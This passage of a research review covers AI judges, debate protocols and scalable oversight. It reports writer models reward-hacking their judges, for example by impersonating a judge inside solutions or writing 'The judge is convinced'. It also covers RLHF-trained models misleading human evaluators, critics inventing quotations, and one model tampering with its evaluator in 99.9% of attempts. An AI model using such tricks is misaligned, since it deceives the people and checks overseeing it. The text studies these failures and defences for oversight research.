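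Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers decide case by case, by comparing the critic's verdicts with those of the judge alone on a small sample of answers known to be right or wrong. This is easy for code or maths, but for the tasks they ultimately care about, such as judging research ideas or experimental designs, someone first has to establish which answers are right.

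## What happens when the writer is trained to win the judge's approval

A sample of answers with known labels shows how well a judge evaluates the writer's current answers. Training changes the writer in whatever way wins more approval, so the sample soon goes out of date. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of a writer's wrong answers contain the sentence "I have double-checked this result." The judge approves 60% of the wrong answers with that sentence and 10% of the others, so its false acceptance rate is 12.5%. Training rewards approved answers, so the sentence becomes more common. Once every wrong answer contains it, the false acceptance rate is 60%, even though the judge is the same and the problems are no harder.

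Training a writer against a judge steers it toward the judge's weaknesses, whereas a single test reveals them only as often as the writer happens to hit them. The strong writers that Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested made subtle mistakes, but they hadn't been trained against the judges that graded them. In the work of Zhao and colleagues, a model that was trained against its judge began answering maths problems with the word "Solution".

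### Training on human approval

The best-known early result concerns human judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict people's ratings, and the writer learns to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes wrong answers more convincing to people. They trained one small model to answer two-choice questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset and argue for its choice, and another to write programs.

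For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such stories and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. New evaluators then judged the models' work from before and after training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. The table gives their false acceptance rates on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

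| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised the evaluators' overall approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely made the models more accurate. Before training, an argument might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and the invented evidence was more plausible. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One trained model's program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easy to find.

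*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) traces much of this to faults in the training set-up. The code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward models received no story at all. The writer couldn't learn to be right, and the reward model couldn't be used to check its answers, so training could only teach the writer to sound convincing.

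Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full stories for both models, a newer writer, and a prompt that let the writer reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the new writer but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The original result therefore also depended on something other than the missing text.

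In a reply printed with the critique, Wen and colleagues defended the set-up as realistic, saying that many developers cut long inputs to save computing power and that people often have no time to read a long source. But their evaluators had the story while the reward models didn't, and the paper hadn't mentioned this difference. The story results are best read as a case in which the reward can't depend on the truth. The programming result is more reliable. The code also cut about a third of the programming problems short, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect. They didn't repeat any of the tests with people.

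### A frozen judge and competition mathematics

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a cleaner test, with an AI judge that could see the whole problem. The writer was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was not trained. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The team used the correct answers only for measurement. They trained the writer on half of the problems and measured accuracy on the other half.

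In the baseline, the judge read the writer's solution and decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, a critic first wrote a short objection, and the judge read both. One model learned to be both writer and critic, with a different prompt for each, and the judge never saw its private reasoning in either role. A third version rewarded the writer for matching the true answer, to show how much it could learn from a perfect judge.

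The team tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely its verdicts follow the truth:

MCC = (*a* × *d* − *b* × *c*) ÷ √((*a* + *b*) × (*a* + *c*) × (*d* + *b*) × (*d* + *c*))

Here *a* is the number of right answers approved, *b* wrong answers approved, *c* right answers rejected and *d* wrong answers rejected. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are right scores 0.

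In an invented example, a writer gets 70 of 100 problems right. At first the judge approves 63 of the right answers and 9 of the 30 wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.61. Later the writer still gets 70 right, but the judge approves 69 of them and 24 of the wrong ones. The false acceptance rate has risen from 30% to 80% and the MCC has dropped to 0.33, even though the rise in total approvals from 72 to 93 makes training appear to be going well. The MCC also falls when a judge starts rejecting right answers, so a drop alone doesn't show which kind of error is growing.

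### What the critic added

Without a critic, the writer's accuracy peaked early and then declined, while its reward kept rising. The judge's MCC fell steadily. The judge was approving more answers while fewer were correct, so the additional errors must have been mainly false acceptances. With a critic, the MCC took much longer to fall, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
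|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The true answers were worth 4.7 percentage points more than the judge alone, and the critic recovered 2.1 of those points:

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 45%

The 45% is a rough figure that combines three runs without a critic, four with one, and a single run with true answers. If the debate runs' peak were at the bottom of its 95% interval, 73.7%, the share recovered would be about 23%. The team estimates a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

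The shape of the curves matters more than the two points. A developer who knows the right answers can stop training when accuracy peaks, but wouldn't need a judge in the first place. A developer who doesn't know them can't tell from the rising reward that accuracy has begun to fall. Debate takes longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each training batch goes to the writer's solutions, but training past that peak lowers accuracy only slightly.

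### How the writer fooled the judge

The baseline writer's main trick was to impersonate the judge or a critic inside its solution and comment on how good the solution was. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. Against a weakened judge, it wrote remarks such as "The judge is convinced". It also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written checks shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

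Tricks like these work on almost any problem, which may be why they spread so easily. When the team trained the writer on true answers, it did much better on the training problems than on new ones. When they trained it on the judge's verdicts, it kept far more of its reward on new problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a writer could learn from a few exploitable problems in a large training set how to fool the judge on all the others.

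Two simpler remedies failed. In one, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the better one, in the hope that the comparison would make wrong solutions easier to spot. The writer hacked this judge faster than it hacked the baseline judge. In the other, the writer had to write its solution in short numbered steps. Its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, possibly because the format interfered with its reasoning.

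In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues say the writer hacked the judge in every set-up without a critic. They suspect that strong enough training will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. If so, a more capable judge would delay the problem without solving it.

### A judge with less time to think

To test part of this idea, the team weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words, so it could rarely solve a problem itself. Without a critic, the writer hacked this judge sooner. A critic slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and letting the writer rebut the critic slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the writer reached nearly the same accuracy as with the standard judge and a critic. The rebuttal made no difference with the standard judge, whose MCC was already holding up.

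Capability therefore protected the judge here, if capability means more reasoning before the verdict. The comparison used one model with and without its reasoning, so it doesn't show whether a much larger judge would stay accurate for even longer. The weakened judge with a rebuttal started with a lower MCC than the standard judge with a critic, but its MCC fell at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the speed of the decline matters more than the starting level. If they are right, a developer who chose a judge by its score before training would be using the less important measure.

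The rebuttals weren't especially honest. With the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or claimed that the writer had misread the question, and the writer replied in bold and capital letters. The judge still focused more on the mathematics with the rebuttals than without them.

In another test, the team told the writer to give wrong answers. At first it did, sometimes revealing this by mentioning the instruction. With training, it soon stopped following the instruction, with or without a critic, and its accuracy peaked at a similar level to before. Early in training, being right was evidently still the easier way to win approval. The writer came to rely on tricks later, when it had less to gain from better mathematics.

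### The critic learns tricks too

A critic gets more reward when the judge rejects the solution, whether or not the solution is right. The standard prompt instructed the critic to be an "honest broker" and confirm right answers. It often confirmed them early in training but rarely did by the end. Its later objections included both real gaps in the reasoning and quibbles, such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles won some of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority.

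Writing longer objections was a more effective trick. In early runs with no word limit, the critic's objections grew much longer, it won on almost every problem, and the writer's accuracy collapsed. The team therefore penalised critics for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits kept training stable, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. An objection to a subtle error may need more room than a short limit allows. Kenton and colleagues think debate training with current models leads to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

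The team is less concerned about dishonest critics than dishonest writers, because a developer would keep only the writer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. A critic can exaggerate freely if this forces the writer to be right, but the judge also has to accept the critic's objection when the error is real. To test this, the team trained a critic using the true answers while the writer stayed fixed. The critic learned fairly well to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on persuading the judge to reach the correct verdict. The team suggests that the judge was too erratic or too fixed in its verdicts to learn from the critic, whose own ability to assess solutions was not the main obstacle.

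### When the judge rejects right answers

An earlier experiment with the same basic design had a less encouraging result. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as both writer and critic. The problems were the harder ones from MATH, an older set of competition questions, and the judge was either Llama-3.1-8B or a copy of the Qwen model. In the longer version of the debate, the writer proposed a solution, the critic objected, the writer replied, and the critic responded once more.

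The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer debates, it also learned to say at first that the solution looked correct and then denounce it in its final turn, when the writer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the Llama judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more right answers. The same thing happened to the stronger Qwen judge, but more slowly and less severely.

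This is the opposite of the error the baseline writer exploited in the Google DeepMind study. A judge that rejects nearly everything has a low false acceptance rate, but its approval no longer helps much in deciding which answers to trust.

The writer's accuracy on new problems still kept rising. With the Llama judge, it ended higher than in consultancy but lower than when true answers were used as the reward. The comparison with consultancy is tentative, because it comes from one random seed and Wells and colleagues spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. A writer can learn from a judge that rejects most right answers because training compares its attempts at a problem with one another. If the judge approves 10% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, for example, most attempts fail, but a right answer is five times as likely to win approval, so training favours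 it. The simple model of Rad and colleagues predicts the same.

Debate protected the judge in one study and corrupted it in the other, a difference that Kenton and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the task. The Qwen model used by Wells and colleagues could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge solutions to them, so it had little left to learn except persuasion. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The writer that Kenton and colleagues trained still had plenty of mathematics to learn. They also used more capable models and harder problems, and trained all of the model's parameters.

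The word limit may matter at least as much. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens per turn, several times more than 150 words, and the DeepMind critics also came to dominate when they had no limit. The two studies agree that an unrestrained critic will hack the judge. No experiment has yet varied the difficulty of the task and the length of the objections separately. Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game, because the critic always gained from a rejection and always spoke last. They suggest penalising critics when the writer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at once, but they don't know whether these changes would work or only expose subtler tricks.

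### Does the critic have to learn as well?

Training both the writer and the critic is expensive and unstable, so a fixed critic would be preferable if it worked. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, frozen critics did no better than having no critic, so the team called joint training essential. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*. They selected the most successful of many drafts instead of training the models, and tested this on programming, puzzles and formal proofs. Improving the writer against a fixed critic helped about as much as improving both sides. Selection sometimes overfitted to the judge, and extra rounds of debate reduced this, as the rebuttal did for the weakened judge at DeepMind.

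Choosing among drafts finds only tricks that the model already produces now and then, while training can reinforce a trick that the original model would almost never have produced. A fixed critic might work against drafts chosen this way but fail against a trained writer. If so, the DeepMind result is the better guide to training, although it rests on preliminary runs.

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* returns to the 2018 experiment in which agents chose which pixels an image classifier would see. When the judge was kept fixed, more capable agents made consultancy less accurate but left debate's accuracy unchanged. When the judge was trained on the agents' choices, consultancy did about as well as debate. Much of the damage in consultancy may therefore come from keeping the judge fixed, but training it requires examples with known answers.

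### Juries against a trained debater

A mixed panel of judges is another possible defence, since a trick that works on one judge may fail on the others. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue for this in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, which concerns debates that narrow step by step, like the one about counting primes. According to Carro and colleagues, their argument is that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and a diverse jury might reduce that risk.

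Even a judge that is rarely wrong can be exploited if a dishonest debater can choose which claim to dispute. Suppose the judge is wrong about 1% of claims and the debater can steer the dispute towards any of 100 claims. The chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If three judges vote and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about only 0.03% of claims, and the chance that it is wrong about at least one of the 100 drops to about 3%. If the three judges are copies that make the same errors, the chance stays at 63%.

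Real juries fall somewhere between these cases, because different models share many of their errors. The disappointing votes among AI judges in the study by Carro and colleagues are inconclusive, because the study used no mixed panels and the debaters weren't trained against the jury. The debaters also argued for assigned statements, so the votes measured how juries do on average, whereas Voudouris and colleagues are concerned with the worst claims a debater could steer a jury towards.

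## Asking for evidence the judge can check instead of argument

A critic, a word limit or a jury can make a judge harder to hack, but the judge still decides by weighing arguments, and training can keep producing arguments that work on it. Another remedy is to base approval on evidence the judge can check, which stays the same however well anyone presents it. A program that prints the wrong number does so however its author describes it. If a judge decided only by running the program, its persuasion effect would be zero. Its false acceptance rate could still be high, because the check may cover too little and the writer may influence what the judge checks.

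### Quotations that a program has verified

In the story debates run by Khan and colleagues, a program marked quotations as genuine when their exact words appeared in the story. The researchers instructed judges to trust only the quotations it had verified.

The AI judge did worst when it saw only arguments, in both debate and consultancy. AI judges sometimes accepted quotations marked as unverified, despite the instructions. A developer could prevent that by deleting these quotations before the judge reads the exchange.

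A quote that exactly matches the text proves only that the words occur in the story. If a mutineer tells the crew that the captain has drowned, and the captain turns up alive two chapters later, a consultant can quote the mutineer accurately and leave out the later chapter. If the judge asks for contrary evidence and gets none, it can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is withholding it. Only an opponent or a judge that can search the source can expose the omission.

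Some right answers are also hard to support with a quotation. Khan and colleagues found that this difficulty contributed to 26% of human judges' mistakes in debates, and that in 14% of the mistakes the right answer required large inferences beyond the text. They also note that stronger models may have knowledge they can't easily cite a source for.

### A few questions to a fact-checker

A judge that can't read the source could ask another model to check particular claims, but in one small experiment this made the judge worse. The debates were about three invented continents, each described in about a page. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and argued for three rounds, one for the right answer to a question and one for a plausible wrong answer. The judge hadn't read the description, but it could ask a third copy whether the text supported statements it chose from the debate.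 The third copy could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

Each of the 106 questions had three debates, and the judges saw the same debates with different numbers of checks. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Checks allowed | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Llama 3 8B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 (39 debates only) | 0.0% | not tested |

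The larger judge made 6 mistakes in 318 debates without checks and 30 with two checks, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The smaller judge's changes are less certain.

In the debates that a judge got right without fact-checks but wrong with them, checking did harm in two ways. In about 60% of these debates for the larger judge, the fact-checker rejected a statement by the honest debater that was true or nearly true. For example, the judge asked whether an authority had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but not whether it was disputed, so the fact-checker should have replied "not addressed", but it replied "no". In about 80% of these debates for the smaller judge, the fact-checker confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, and the judge took this as support for the wrong answer.

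A confirmed fact is weak evidence that a debater is honest, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 90% of an honest debater's statements are true and 80% of a dishonest one's. If the fact-checker makes no mistakes, a "yes" is only 1.125 times as likely for the honest debater, while a "no" is twice as likely for the dishonest one. If the fact-checker wrongly rejects a tenth of the true statements, the honest debater gets a "no" 19% of the time and the dishonest one 28%, so a "no" is only about 1.5 times as likely for the dishonest debater. A judge that treats either reply as decisive will do worse than one that ignores both.

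The larger judge was also right in 312 of the 318 debates to begin with, so nearly anything that made it reconsider was likely to do more harm than good. The perfect score with 20 checks doesn't show that thorough checking beats none, since a judge with a 1.9% error rate would average less than one mistake in 39 debates. The experiment is better evidence that a judge can misuse a few checks than that checking is harmful in general.

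### Running the work instead of reading about it

For computer programs, the judge can often run the code instead of using a fact-checking model. Judges that only read are easy to distract. *R2E-Gym* (2025) examined judges that assess an AI agent's repair of a software bug without running the code. These judges relied heavily on the agent's written thoughts, more than on the repair itself, and one approved an incorrect repair while paying most attention to those thoughts.

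Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained judges to write and run short Python programs before giving a verdict. Such a judge can count the words in an answer that was supposed to have exactly 100, or recalculate a sum. It could run code up to three times per verdict, and its reward in training was

reward = correct verdict × (0.1 + 0.9 × clean run)

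where each term on the right is 1 or 0. A clean run meant a properly formatted verdict and code without errors. On questions about safety and general helpfulness, the judge earned the full reward only if it ran no code, which discouraged pointless checks.

Across seven benchmarks, Xu and colleagues' judges, which can run code, beat strong judges that reasoned only in text by up to 6.4% when scoring single answers and 7.7% when choosing between two. A version with 8 billion parameters reached 96% of Claude Opus 4's score on a test of picking the best of several answers. So a small judge that can run code may come close to a much more capable one that reasons only in text. The judges compared also differed in training, so running code may not account for all of the gain. The comparisons measure overall accuracy, not the false acceptance rate. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Findeis and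 colleagues, who gave judges code execution and web search and found consistent gains whose size depended on the task.

Tests also accept some wrong answers, because they check only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. Gupta and Joshi collect several measurements of this, including one on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug-fixing tasks. An attacker that could keep trying found a repair that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks, compared with 18.4% for a single attempt. This difference matters for training, because a writer gets a great many attempts there.

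More tests don't necessarily solve this. When language models wrote tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the correct repair. *VerifierBench* (2026) measures how well AI agents write checking programs by running the programs on hidden right and wrong solutions. While writing its program, an agent can try it only on solutions it makes up itself. If the agent has misunderstood the task, its program and its practice solutions may well contain the same misunderstanding.

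The test program has to run somewhere the writer can't access, because a writer with access can replace it. In one training run that Gupta and Joshi describe, a small model called Phi-4-mini ended up tampering with its evaluator in 99.9% of attempts while solving only 1.2% of the problems.

Formal proofs come closest to evidence that can't be faked. In a proof language such as Lean, a small program checks every step and rejects invalid ones, however persuasive the argument for them. But the program checks only a proof of the formal statement, which may not match the intended question. For example, a careless translation might produce a theorem about every even prime greater than 2. No such primes exist, so any claim about them is true and easy to prove. An audit of five benchmarks, which Gupta and Joshi also cite, reported 4,833 problems, including empty statements like this one and statements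 that nobody could prove. In another system, a model translated answers into formal statements before proving them, and 15.5% of the answers that passed were wrong. Deciding whether a formal statement matches the question still takes judgement, and a persuasive explanation could mislead the judge.

When an agent's task is to change something on a computer, the judge can look at the result. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a judge that inspects files, saved records and the state of the machine, choosing each check based on what the last one showed. It can also abstain if the evidence is inconclusive. A judge that had to accept or reject would have to guess, and a confident report from the agent may well determine its guess. Abstaining avoids this, but someone still has to deal with the undecided cases.

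### Training the writer to make its mistakes visible

Most written answers can't be checked by running them, but a developer can train the writer to produce solutions in which mistakes are easy to find. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this with models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school maths problems.

They first trained a writer only to get the answers right. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds per solution got slower and less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones. A writer can evidently become hard to check even when its training doesn't reward persuasion.

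The team then set up a game between a writer and a smaller judge. In each round, they first trained the judge to score right solutions above wrong ones. They then trained the writer in two roles, helpful and sneaky, with a different prompt for each. The helpful writer had to be right and convincing, and the sneaky writer had to be wrong and convincing. If *v* is the judge's score for a solution minus its average score for attempts at the same problem, the reward in the best-performing version was:

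- −1 if *v* was zero or less
- *v* if *v* was positive and the solution suited the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky)
- −*v* if *v* was positive and the solution didn't suit the role

In the next round, a new judge trained on solutions from the earlier writers, including the tricks that had fooled previous judges.

The sneaky writer needed more training each round to make its wrong solutions as convincing as right ones. The helpful writer became more accurate, and by the end people could judge its solutions as easily as the original model's. But it remained less accurate than the writer trained only on right answers, a gap the team calls a "legibility tax". The sneaky writer's mistakes also became harder for people to spot, but this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

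Larger judges were harder to fool, up to a point. Kirchner and colleagues trained new writers purely to deceive each judge. After the first round, none of these writers learned to fool a judge with a hundredth of the writer's training compute within 8,000 training steps. A judge with a thousandth of the writer's compute remained vulnerable until the last of the five rounds. But a judge as large as the writer didn't become more robust from round to round, and the solutions became hard to read. The team suspects that a writer can more easily predict the mistakes of a judge that resembles it. Training was also unstable when the judge had only a ten-thousandth of the writer's compute. The researchers can't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

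Another version of the reward gave no credit for being convincing unless the solution suited the role, and it worked less well. The team attributes this to the two roles quickly developing distinct styles, which meant a judge could learn to recognise the sneaky style without learning much about correctness.

The method needs an answer key both to train the judge and to reward the writer. A developer would have to train on problems with known answers and hope that the habit of writing checkable solutions carries over to other problems. The transfer from small judges to people is encouraging, but it was shown only on grade-school maths problems.

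Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe a review in which a person accepts a model's claim only after it passes enough small checks, and rejects it as soon as it fails one. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers.

One of their examples is a claim that multiplying two large matrices (tables of numbers) gives a third. Redoing the multiplication takes a long time, but the reviewer can instead multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones, which takes much less work, and see whether the results match. If the claimed product is wrong, each check exposes it at least half the time. A wrong product therefore passes five checks at most about 3% of the time and ten at most 0.1%.

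More checks also give a right answer more chances to fail. If the reviewer wrongly fails it on 2% of checks, a right answer passes all five checks about 90% of the time, but all ten only about 82% of the time. Zhang and colleagues derive how many checks a reviewer can use given both kinds of error.

Their guarantee depends on knowing how likely a false claim is to pass each check, and that probability is unknown when the check is an AI judge's opinion of an argument. When they simulated the review with two language models on difficult science and general-knowledge questions, the judge rejected most of the wrong answers that the writer was told to defend. But the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest only for some tasks and pairs of models.

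### When neither side can find the false step

The original debate proposal also aimed to replace a large judgement with a small check. In its example about counting primes, the opponent keeps pointing to the half of the range with the wrong count. This only works if the opponent knows which half that is. In 2020, Beth Barnes described the problem that arises when it doesn't know as the obfuscated arguments problem, which had come up in debate experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem.

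Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the claim is false, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater divides the candidates for the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains it. One of these ten claims must be false, but the opponent would have to factor the number to find out which, and no known method can do this in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. An opponent who guesses will usually pick a true claim and lose, even though both debaters know the argument is wrong.

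Brown-Cohen and colleagues change what the second debater does. The first debater, the prover, splits its claim into a few smaller ones. The second, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the process repeats on that smaller claim until they reach one the judge can decide directly. The prover gains whatever the estimator loses, in proportion to how far off the estimate was.

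In the example, the estimator can assign each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. A prover that picks a claim at random and challenges that estimate as too low has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so on average it gains nothing. To do better, it would need information about which claim is false, which it doesn't have.

The theorem makes two demands on a right answer. The prover needs a way of splitting the claim such that it can answer every part itself. The split must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole:

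chance that the whole is wrong ≤ ρ × ε, if each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong

A small ρ makes an argument robust. If a claim depends on a majority of studies supporting it and two thirds do, ρ is about 4, however many studies there are. If it depends on all 100 steps of an argument being right, ρ is 100.

When a claim meets both demands, an honest prover is guaranteed a minimum average payoff, whatever the estimator does. Against a dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the average payoff close to what the prover earns from the questions it gets right. This estimator needs more computation than the prover, and the amount grows exponentially with the number of parts in each split, so each split must have few parts. If every workable split of a right answer is unstable, the protocol rejects the answer, which lowers the true acceptance rate in exchange for protection against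 false acceptance.

The way an earlier version of the paper defined stability caused an error in its main theorem. The three authors who found the error also fixed it in a version dated July 2026, and in October 2026 they published a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets the second debater object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, and the first debater then loses at once. Otherwise, the second debater picks one of the smaller claims by weighted chance, and the debate continues on that claim.

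Suppose the first debater says that 66 of 99 published papers support a claim, and that a majority is enough. If the conclusion is wrong, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, because otherwise at least 50 would remain, which is still a majority. Checking one of the 66 at random therefore exposes the lie at least a quarter of the time, and checking ten exposes it about 95% of the time. The second debater doesn't need to know in advance which papers are bad. If the first debater had claimed only 50 supporting papers, the second debater would win by pointing out that a single bad one could change the result.

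Real disputes may need several such steps. If the original answer is wrong, the first debater loses a single debate with a probability of at least

1 ÷ ρ^*d*

where ρ is the highest sensitivity allowed and *d* is the number of steps. With ρ at 4 and three steps, this is only 1 in 64, so it takes 191 debates to catch a wrong answer with 95% probability. That is a lot, but checking every final claim would mean checking 99³, or about 970,000 of them.

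The newer guarantee is stronger because it holds for each wrong answer, while the earlier one holds only on average over many questions. The second debater can also use the same strategy against any opponent, whereas the estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover it faces, which makes it harder to reach through training. An honest first debater still needs a stable way to split the claim and must be able to answer every part. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only access to the judge is through questions and answers, and if the final questions are all different.

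Both theorems treat the judge's answer to the last small question as the truth, which is a demanding assumption for an AI judge with systematic errors. The random choice in the October protocol makes it harder to steer a debate towards a claim that the judge gets wrong, but the first debater still decides how to split the argument. People can also find small steps hard to judge. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

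### Changing only the judge

Developers could also leave the evidence as it is and change the judge. The simplest change is to hide the writer's argument, which would have prevented many of Claude Opus 4.5's false acceptances in the puzzle experiment by Elasky and colleagues. But hiding the argument also removes information that can help a judge recognise a right answer or find a mistake.

Training a judge to resist persuasion has a similar drawback. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) showed that models trained only to resist also rejected good corrections. Their alternative, persuasion-balanced training, starts with two small models discussing trivia questions. At each turn, a model writes several possible replies, for example one that gives in and one that holds firm. The researchers score each reply by whether its answer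 is right and how many right answers follow it in the conversation. They then train a model to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using equal numbers of cases where it should resist and where it should give way.

Balanced training reduced the rate at which Llama-3.1-70B adopted misinformation by 38 percentage points and stopped it from changing its answer when someone merely asked if it was sure. On a test with both good and bad persuasion, the training raised the average accuracy of three models from 48.9% to 63.9%. Before training, when Llama-3.1-70B discussed questions with a weaker model, the pair's accuracy was 8.7 points lower if the wrong model spoke first. Training removed most of this difference.

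The trained models changed their answers when they found the proposed answer likely and their own unlikely. How confident the other speaker sounded made little difference. This protects well against bluster, but a judge that knows too little will still find some wrong answers likely. A judge trained this way will probably accept a strong writer's mistake if it seems more plausible than the right answer. The experiments also used conversations between question-answering models, and didn't include a writer trained to defeat a judge.

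Panels are the other common remedy. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The value of a panel depends on how strongly its members' errors are correlated:

effective number of judges = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation)

where *k* is the number of judges. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above about 2.6.

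The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges, or estimating each judge's error rates, recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

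These results may understate the value of panels for two reasons. First, a developer can identify the best judge only by scoring all of them on answers with known labels, and without such labels a panel avoids the risk of picking a bad one. Second, the "right" answer in Kohli's test was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge set-ups to check product data from online shops, the panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes but still beat every one of its members. Judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel. But Hossain and colleagues found that shared errors persisted across model families, prompts and training runs, so using a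 variety of language models can only partly reduce them. If all the panel's members make the same mistake, a failed test can still reveal it, but another vote probably won't.
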